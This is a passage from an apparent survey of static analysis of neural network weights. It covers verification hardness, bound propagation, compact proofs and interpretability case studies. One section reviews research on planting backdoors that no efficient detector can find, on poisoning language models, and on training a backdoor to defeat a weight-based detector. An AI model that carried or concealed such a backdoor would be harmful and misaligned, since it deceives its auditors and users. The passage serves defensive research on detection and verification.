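An analyst may want to know how often a network does something, not just whether it ever does. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) shows that counting the inputs that violate a given property is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The result follows because the reduction from 3-SAT matches solutions to inputs one to one, so counting the inputs also counts the solutions. In the example above, six of the eight assignments make both clauses true, so exactly six permitted inputs give y = 2. The one-to-one match matters because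 the NP-completeness of a problem does not guarantee that its counting version is #P-complete.

Most purposes don't require exact counts. Running a network on 10,000 random inputs estimates the frequency of a behaviour to within about one percentage point. But this is dynamic analysis, and it would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs on one input in a billion.

Analysts may also want to find the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for layered networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a circuit as a set of neurons, and call it sufficient for a behaviour if it still produces that behaviour when all the other neurons are removed. Even for a single known input, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output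 as the whole network. Keeping the network shallow doesn't make the problem easy. For many such problems, they also ruled out efficient algorithms that reliably come close to the best answer, under several definitions of "close".

Problems that ask for a circuit to match the network on all inputs can be even harder, because just checking one proposed circuit requires searching for an input on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference in difficulty to explain a known problem in interpretability research, where a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour on the inputs researchers tried but not on others.

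They also found that some requests are easy to meet. One is to find a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour on a given input, along with a neuron in it whose removal destroys that behaviour. An analyst can remove neurons one at a time until the behaviour disappears, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit may include unnecessary neurons, but the behaviour depends on the one that was put back. Much of the hardness comes from requiring the smallest possible circuit, which an auditor may not need.

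### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

These results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that is fast for every network, but the particular network someone downloads may still be easy to analyse. Cryptographers have proved a different type of theorem, in which an adversary chooses the weights so that every efficient detector does barely better than guessing.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines undetectability by comparing an honest training procedure with a malicious one that also produces a secret key. Whoever has the key can change the network's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. In the paper's example, a company that trains a loan classifier for a bank can sell customers a tiny adjustment to the requested amount that guarantees approval. The backdoor is white-box undetectable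 if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the malicious procedure's networks from the honest one's, even given the architecture and all the weights. For large enough networks, every efficient detector then has an AUC close to 0.5. A weaker version, black-box undetectability, applies to detectors that can only submit inputs and see outputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the black-box version for any model, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This result limits only tests that run the model, so an analyst with the weights might still find the backdoor.

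The white-box theorems are much narrower and cover only two kinds of network, both with one hidden layer of random weights. For random Fourier features, whose hidden layer computes randomly chosen waves, the guarantee rests on the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to the lattice problems used in cryptography. For random ReLU networks, it rests on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). In that problem, a detector must determine whether a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space is equally wide in every direction or slightly stretched along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. This is possible with enough computing time, but researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do it for certain ranges of the problem's parameters.

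Undetectable backdoors could also limit what anyone can establish from weights about a classifier's behaviour, including whether it is robust, meaning that slight changes to an input never change its answer. If a training method that always produced robust classifiers had an undetectable backdoor, there would also be classifiers that are vulnerable on every input, and no efficient algorithm could tell them from the robust ones.

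Nobody deploys language models with one random hidden layer, so later work has tried to cover more realistic networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same white-box definition. Its guarantee relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works and is far too slow for practical use. The honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated programs, so they are an odd baseline for what a normal model looks like.

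*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Its guarantee compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original model that has random noise added. If the original classifier makes its decisions by large enough margins, the noisy copy gives the same answers, so a sound detector shouldn't flag it. But if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient detector can tell the noisy copy from the backdoored model.

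An analyst who had the original weights could subtract them and see that the model had changed. The theorem only implies that the change could pass for harmless noise, which would still look suspicious if the developer had no reason to add noise to a finished model. The guarantee is also asymptotic. The detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as layers get wider, but the theorem gives no figure for a model of a given size. Choudhary and colleagues tested three existing detectors and found an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

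Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee that holds even against detectors with unlimited computing time. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that training leaves alone and that compresses n inputs to a smaller number, m.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much.
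- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

For these networks, the honest and backdoored weights have nearly the same probability distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest advantage any test could have, is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the distance were 0.1 and a detector were equally likely to be shown an honest or a backdoored network, it would be right at most 55% of the time.

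The backdoor built by Bogdanov and colleagues lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same output, for example to make a harmful file look harmless to a filter. They need a cryptographic assumption, again about lattice problems, only to prove that nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. An analyst with unlimited time could find them by exhaustive search but would still not have detected a backdoor, because honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too. The malicious trainer differs from an honest one in knowing where a pair is. Because this is mainly a fact about the trainer, no analysis of the weights could reliably reveal it.

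Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the earlier backdoor construction for random Fourier features gives its owner no real advantage, though it may be undetectable. People without the key can efficiently produce adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides.

### Backdoors installed by training

In all the white-box theorems, the adversary controls some or all of the weights directly, or the random numbers that determine them. Many attackers have less control. The SUDO backdoor described earlier, for example, got into the model through poisoned training examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison training data can't achieve cryptographic secrecy.

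Suppose the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and others as normal. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those labels, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training procedure and get a model that follows the rule with the same error rate. Poisoning can therefore install only rules that can be learned from examples, and a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct any of them. This holds even if the rule depends on a secret key, because the key also has to reach the weights through the labels.

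Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form, each with a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem is sound, but its use to an auditor is limited. The defender needs examples of triggers drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. Someone who has just downloaded a model and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor has no such examples, and Kaneko states that access to the weights doesn't supply them. The defender also trains a new model from scratch and never uses the suspect model's weights. The theorem shows that poisoning can't produce a rule that is easy to install and impossible to learn. It doesn't address whether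 a backdoor can be detected from the trained weights.

### Judging a suspicious input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, made the defender's task easier in another way. Their defender doesn't have to pronounce on a whole model. It receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. They define the task as a game:

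1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but agrees with f on all except a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to work out which.

The trigger must be random. If attackers could choose it before choosing f, they could make the honest and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

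With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. Rare triggers are therefore easier to defend against. The defender learns many new functions from small samples of the suspect function's outputs and takes a vote among them on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects few inputs, most samples contain none of them, so the vote gives the answer the function would have given without the backdoor.

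Christiano and colleagues proved that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable, it is also efficiently defendable. They also proved that the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Under those assumptions, even a defender who is given the complete circuit and the trigger input can do little better than guess whether that input is a trigger.

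Their positive result is for decision trees, which answer after a series of yes/no checks on the input. The defender only has to count the checks the tree makes before it answers. Suppose ε is at most 2⁻⁶⁰ and inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. If the honest tree makes a checks on the trigger and the backdoored tree makes b, then at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs pass through the same checks in both trees and get conflicting answers. So a + b is at least 60, and one of the trees makes at least 30 checks. In an honest tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of needing that many checks. An input that does is almost certainly a trigger in a backdoored tree.

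This defence is much faster than learning the tree, and it relies on how the tree computes its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and they have few other examples. One obstacle, described in the previous section, is that the same function can have many forms. They give a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, but is written so that every gate receives every combination of values fairly often. A defender looking for rarely used parts would find nothing without first rewriting the formula. Nobody has found an equivalent of the depth check for neural networks in general.

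### Worst cases and trained networks

Gradient descent on ordinary data is unlikely to produce a disguised 3-SAT problem, and Christiano and colleagues think it equally unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits. Networks used in practice can also be much easier to analyze than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. The naive method could have needed 2³⁰⁰ separate calculations, but their program could ignore most of the neurons during its search.

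Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers don't yet know enough about real interpretability problems to say which assumptions would make them easier. This defence seems right but limited. The hardness theorems leave open whether trained networks are hard to analyse, and no theorem shows that they are easy. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that training could obfuscate a model in a looser sense, since ordinary networks are already difficult to reverse engineer. They suggest that records of the training process could help, much as the key used to build their own obfuscated circuit would make that circuit easy to understand.

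The undetectability theorems therefore don't apply to weights that came from ordinary training, but if a stranger could set the weights freely, a clean result from a static detector can't be a guarantee. An intermediate case is an attacker who installs a backdoor by training and also trains the model to pass inspection. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered parts of trigger phrases from the weights of small fine-tuned language models, and presents this as an instance of Kaneko's argument. When Khilar then acted as the attacker and added the detection statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed on every model tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

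## Proofs and estimates of behaviour computed from weights

The hardness theorems rule out an efficient method that answers every question about every network exactly. They still allow methods that sometimes return no answer, and estimates that are usually close. Both need a statement of which inputs matter as well as the weights.

### Bounds over a region of inputs

The two-neuron network from the discussion of symmetries computes

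h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1)
y = 2h₁ − h₂

Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1. Then x₁ + 2x₂ lies between 0 and 3, and 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 lies between 0 and 4. Neither range goes below zero, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. So y is at least 2·0 − 4 = −4 and at most 2·3 − 0 = 6. This calculation, called interval bound propagation, proves in a few steps that y never reaches 7 for any of the infinitely many inputs in this region. The method doesn't run the network on individual inputs, but it does apply the layers to the whole region at once, so it is a borderline case of static analysis as defined earlier.

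The true range of y is only −2 to 4. The bound is loose because it combines extremes that can't occur together. For example, y = −4 would need h₁ = 0, which happens only at (0, 0), and h₂ = 4, which happens only at (1, 0). As a result, the method can't determine whether y ever exceeds 5.

Depth makes this much worse. Suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b from two numbers a and b, and the next computes half the sum and half the difference of those results, with biases that keep every neuron on. Apart from constants, the two layers together return a and b unchanged. If a and b have ranges of width 1, interval propagation gives ranges of width 2 after the first layer and still 2 after the second, where the true width is 1. Each further pair of layers doubles the computed width again, so after 20 layers the bound is 1,024 times too wide.

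Modern verifiers reduce the problem by describing each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of just a range, so that a and b can cancel. That would give the exact answer in both examples above, because no neuron switches off. If a neuron's input u can range from −1 to 2, the neuron could be on or off, so the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines, such as 0 and ⅔(u + 1). The gap between the lines makes the bound looser.

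The other technique, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Splitting the small network's input region at x₁ = ½ tightens the plain interval bound from [−4, 6] to [−3, 5], which proves that y cannot exceed 5. Verifiers also split on whether a particular neuron is on or off. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every split, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

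### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests these programs on standard problems with time limits. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the program must either prove that the condition always holds in that region or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the 2026 edition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its creators built in two months using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second.

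| Networks | Parameters | Region of inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 variables between 0 and 1 | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, each value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | One image with small changes | 160 of 200 |
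| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with from one to all 150,528 values changed | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The size of the region and the kind of nonlinear function matter more, and the vision transformers were hard even though their designers had made them unusually shallow and narrow. The 3-SAT networks use nearly the same construction as the hardness proof in the previous section, but random formulas of this size are evidently manageable. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the worst case.

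Nearly all the results for large networks concern inputs close to one given image. The analyst has to supply the image and its correct label, so a proof doesn't apply to other images. Proofs that cover every possible input are for networks with very few input variables, such as those in a set of 12 safety problems for control systems, which have two to six input variables and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

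The competition doesn't yet require proofs that a separate program could check, so a tool that wrongly reports a problem as proved loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported all 200 vision transformer problems as proved, 77 more than the winner. These results may be correct, but the problem set contains almost no known counterexamples that would expose a mistake, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

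For language models, the provable regions are tiny. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to show that GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would keep predicting the same next token if its input embeddings moved by up to 0.002, which is normally much too small a change to turn one token into another. The method succeeded on 40% of the inputs tested. It depends on a safety factor, which the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 after some certificates at the lower value turned out to be false. Because they chose the factor this way, the result is strong evidence but not quite a proof.

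### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

Verifiers work from the layer formulas, without using any knowledge of what a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether that knowledge makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters. There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so one can find a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

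The mechanism can be read from products of weight matrices. Multiplying the embedding, query and key matrices gives a 64 × 64 table of attention scores. The table's largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so the table consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the number attended to, whatever the last number in the sequence is. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. A second table, built from the value and output matrices, shows that the head mostly copies whatever it attends to, so the model outputs the largest number in the sequence.

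A proof can use this structure to cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues showed that the model must get a sequence such as 5, 20, 40, 17 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These contain only the maximum (40), the last number (17) and at most one other number from the original. There are at most 64³ such combinations, and tables prepared in advance can supply much of the calculation for them. Further shortcuts avoid going through these combinations by assuming the worst about each part of the model separately.

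| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Worst case for each part, with a correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank approximations with crude error bounds | 2²² | 0.0003% |

All these figures are averages for the same models, so the true accuracy is the same in every row. Going from 2⁴⁷ to 2²⁵ operations reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the average by less than five percentage points. After that, even small reductions in computation lower the average substantially.

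The correction in the third row addresses the same looseness as in the interval example. When two parts of a model depend on the same number, taking the worst case of each part separately may use two different values for that number. If one part depends mainly on the shared number, that part's average can be moved into the other part's calculation, so only the small remainder needs a separate worst case.

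Gross and colleagues also compared models using proofs of the same length, and found that the models whose attention table was closest to a single pattern tended to get the tightest bounds. This makes a proof a fairly demanding test of an interpretation, because anything the interpretation leaves out loosens the bound.

It also leads to the main obstacle, because removing the first pattern from each matrix leaves a residue with no apparent structure, and a bound must allow for these residues combining in the most harmful way. For example, a thousand errors of size 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.3, but a proof must allow for a total of 10 unless it rules out their all having the same sign. When Gross and colleagues approximated the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the worst-case error for their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and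 the proof established nothing useful. Multiplying the matrices out would avoid this but lose the saving in computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would make compact proofs about deep networks harder to find.

### Estimating an average without sampling

Researchers who don't need a guarantee can estimate a network's behaviour by assuming that unstructured errors mostly cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, is developing such methods, which describe the distribution of inputs with a few statistics and calculate how each layer changes those statistics.

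In the two-neuron network, let x₁ and x₂ now be independent draws from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum x₁ + 2x₂ is then normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + 4 = 5. Likewise, 3x₁ − x₂ + 1 has mean 1 and variance 9 + 1 = 10, and the covariance of the two is 1·3 + 2·(−1) = 1. For a normal input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average output of a ReLU neuron is

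μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left. This gives 0.892 for h₁ and 1.824 for h₂, so the average of y is 2·0.892 − 1.824 = −0.04. Random sampling would need about 100,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

Continuing to another layer also requires the variances of h₁ and h₂ and their covariance, which is about 0.32 here. The next layer's inputs are not exactly normal, since h₁ and h₂ can't be negative. In a wide network, though, each neuron sums many such terms, and the result is close to normal. More accurate versions of the method also track higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that measure departure from a normal distribution.

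*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests estimates computed from the weights of layered ReLU networks with random, untrained weights. At width 256 and with the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less mean squared error than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less for networks with four (327,680 weights). With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling.

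Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of any fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the width, provided the error target is small enough. The proof does not cover ReLU. Nobody knows whether such methods can match sampling in very deep random networks, or in narrow ones when the required accuracy is very high.

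### Rare outputs

Sampling usually misses very rare outputs, so it tends to estimate their probability as zero. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to find better estimates for small transformers, where the rare event was the model outputting a particular token.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for the bias. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the biased sample than among ordinary inputs, it counts for a thousandth as much. The other approach runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its internal values and extrapolates to the rare token. Importance sampling did better overall. In one comparison across eight input distributions, its best version had an average error score of 2.2, against 3.8 for the best extrapolation and 6.5 for always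 giving the same estimate. Both approaches beat plain sampling, but they run the suspect model, so neither is static analysis.

ARC then turned to simpler networks, where a calculation from weights alone was more realistic. In the random networks of width 256, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last layer exceeds a high threshold. With a computing budget equal to 5,695 runs of the network, their method had a typical error below 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. It remained better than the alternatives for events nearly a hundred times rarer. This is the most relevant result here to the search for hidden misbehaviour, but the weights were random and the behaviour was only a large value in the last layer.

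### Very small trained networks

Training makes the problem much harder. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. Several are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

The version for two numbers has 10 parameters, and ARC's researchers understand it completely. From its weights they could write down an idealised version:

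h = (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀))
h′ = (ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + x₁), ReLU(h₁ − h₂ − x₁))
scores = (h′₁ − h′₂, h′₂ − h′₁)

For the sequence 3, 1, the hidden values are first (3, 0) and then (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. In general, the first score is x₁ − x₀, which is positive exactly when the first number is smaller. The trained network's weights are less tidy, and in the regions that matter it weighs the two numbers equally only to within about one part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have required tens of thousands of runs.

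This analysis checked each linear piece of the network's function, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. For a version with 32 parameters and three input numbers, ARC's researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the work. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they more or less understand the network.

ARC has not yet found a way to use the weights of a 432-parameter network to estimate its accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. The network reads ten numbers and identifies the second-largest correctly 95.3% of the time. Five of its 16 hidden neurons have a clear role. For instance, one tracks the largest number before the latest, and another tracks how far the latest number exceeds it. Others track the maximum with one position left out, which helps because the second-largest number is the maximum once the largest is removed. Most of the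 other 11 neurons have denser connections and are hard to describe this way, and the errors in approximate descriptions add up. ARC has published the estimation task as an open challenge and says that success would be a major research breakthrough.

The method works on random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights but fails on a trained one with 432. Training selects weights for how they work together, which creates structure that random weights lack and the statistics miss. Wu and colleagues may have seen this effect when they used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

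The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also conjectures, more broadly, that a calculation based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, if the analyst has suitable information about how the weights came about, such as a record of training. If that information turns out to be necessary, a weight file alone wouldn't be enough. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that good estimates for the most advanced models could reveal deceptive ones during training, though this is still a very long way off.

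### The inputs a weight file doesn't supply

Any statement about an average or a frequency depends on how often each input occurs, which the weights do not specify. The two-neuron network has an average output of −0.04 when its inputs follow the standard normal distribution, and exactly 1 when they are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Gross and colleagues assumed that every sequence of four numbers is equally likely. Their models copy numbers below about 7 less reliably, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers, so this hardly affects the overall accuracy. The model could be much less accurate for a user who enters only small numbers, and the proved figure wouldn't apply to them.

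Language models are harder because no formula describes the distribution of text that people will type. Wu and colleagues list inputs known only through examples as an open challenge. Even a perfect estimate for ordinary text would reveal little about a backdoor whose trigger almost never appears in it. A worst-case bound over all prompts would cover the trigger, but no verifier can yet compute one for a language model of useful size.

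## Case studies: algorithms read from the weights of single networks

Gross and colleagues could shorten their proofs because they had already worked out how their models find the largest of four numbers. Researchers have reconstructed algorithms, or parts of them, in several other networks, but rarely by static analysis alone. Usually they form a hypothesis about what a network does from its weights, then run the network to confirm or correct it.

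### An image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from Google that researchers studied in unusual detail for the online journal Distill. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. The weights connecting a neuron in one layer to a neuron in the next form a small grid that can be drawn as a picture.

As in the digit network, these pictures are easy to interpret only in the first layer, where the inputs are pixels. For later layers, *Visualizing Weights* first gives the neurons meanings, mainly through feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. These images serve as names, like the variable names someone makes up while reverse-engineering a program. Once the neurons have names, the weights of a car-detecting neuron show that it responds to windows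 above wheels. Feature visualisation needs no photographs, but it runs the network many times, so the names come from dynamic analysis and only the connections between the named neurons are read from the weights.

The Distill researchers linked neurons several layers apart by multiplying the weight matrices between them and ignoring the nonlinear functions. They call the results expanded weights. One neuron, for example, combines several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights show that, overall, it detects an absence of colour in the centre of its receptive field.

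Expanded weights fail when the nonlinear functions matter. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u), and a third adds them. The third neuron responds when u is strongly positive or strongly negative, but its expanded weight from u is 1 − 1 = 0. The same problem occurs with InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which respond to a change from coarse to fine texture in either direction. Someone reading their expanded weights would wrongly conclude that fine texture has no effect on them.

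Another weakness is that analysts mostly look at the largest weights. *Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much the many small weights contribute to the computation.

A demanding test of such an account is to build the mechanism from it. Members of the same project did this for InceptionV1's curve detectors, setting the weights by hand from their description of the trained ones. The hand-written detectors responded to curves much as the trained ones did, but checking this required running both.

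### Attention heads as tables of tokens

A language model's inputs and outputs are tokens, so its weights can be given meanings without feature visualisation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with one or two layers of attention and no MLPs, leaving out biases and layer normalisation. They multiplied each head's matrices by the embedding W_E (written here with one column per token) and the output matrix W_U:

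attention table = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E
effect table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Both tables have one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. The attention table gives the score between the current token and each earlier token, and the effect table gives how much attending to a given token changes the score of every possible next token. The symmetries of attention described earlier cancel out in both products, so equivalent versions of a head have the same tables.

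For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens with the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), used for both input and output. Suppose W_O W_V has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). These four numbers reveal little by themselves. But multiplying A's vector by the matrix gives (2, 1), and the dot product of that with C's vector is −3, so attending to A lowers the score of C by 3. The full effect table is:

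| Token attended to | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Change in C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| C | −3 | −3 | 6 |

Each token raises its own score more than any other, so this head copies whatever it attends to.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarised each table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a set of weights on the tokens that the table only scales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the set raise each other's scores, as they should in a copying head. The eigenvalues in the example are 9, 1 and 0. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads looked like copying heads by this test, and the largest entries in their tables agreed with this result.

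Elhage and colleagues point out that the test can mislead. An effect table with rows (4, −3, 0), (2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 1, all positive, yet attending to B lowers B's own score by 1.

The tables also show mistakes the model can be expected to make. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither table covers all three words together. The attention table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the effect table separately links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors, which are among the clearest examples of behaviour read from weights, although another head could in principle cancel the effect.

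### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that in small models this mainly produces what they named induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that it will come next. Given the sequence A B C A, it predicts B.

First, a head in layer one attends from each position to the one before and adds that earlier token's identity to the vector. A head in layer two then compares the current token with this added information. Suppose a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0:

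| Position | Token | Added information | Score from position 4 | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | C | "B came before" | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | "C came before" | 0 | 0.7% |

Nearly all the attention goes to position 2. If the second head has the copying table from the previous example, it raises B's score by 1.95 and A's by 0.99, and lowers C's by 2.94, so B has the highest score.

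Part of the evidence for this mechanism came from weights. For every pair of heads in different layers, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrix the first head writes with by the matrices the second head reads with. They compared the size of each product with what random matrices would give. Only one first-layer head stood out, and it affected some second-layer heads through their keys, as the mechanism requires. The researchers later corrected an error in the original figure caused by a software bug. The eigenvalues for both matching and copying were also strongly positive in all the induction heads.

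The rest of the evidence came from running the model. The researchers identified the previous-token head and formed their hypothesis by watching attention on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. They then tested the model on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though knowing which words usually go together could not have helped.

Elhage and colleagues report that large models also contain many induction heads. But they had much less success understanding MLPs, which hold most of a transformer's parameters.

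### Addition on a clock

The best-known algorithm recovered from a transformer with an MLP is for modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so the answer for 50 + 80 is 17. The model has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

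The first clue was in the embedding. Each of its 128 coordinates takes 113 values, one for each number from 0 to 112. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies, found only six large frequencies out of a possible 56. Later parts of the model use five of those six, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. The same five appear at the output end of the model. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the MLP's second matrix by the output matrix and approximated the product with sines and cosines at these frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55% of the product's norm.

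These waves suggest the following algorithm. For each frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. For every possible answer c, the output matrix computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

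A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some of the wrong ones. For 50 + 80, frequency 14 gives the correct answer, 17, a score of 1, but it gives 25 a score of 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the total score is 5 for 17 and 1.4 for 25.

The weights show how the network converts numbers to and from the circle representation. The multiplication in between relies on softmax and ReLU, so Nanda and colleagues needed activations to confirm it. They measured the MLP's activations along the ten directions that the output matrix uses, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The predicted functions of a + b explained more than 90% of the variance in every direction.

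They also intervened in the model to check that it depends on this algorithm. Keeping only those ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing all 113 answers with equal probability. These results are strong evidence that the weights alone could not have provided, since a regular pattern in a matrix might have no effect on the output.

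Another network trained on the same task may use a different method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how different training settings led to different mechanisms. Some simple layered networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. For 113 numbers, that would be 56 frequencies instead of five.

### Logical formulas

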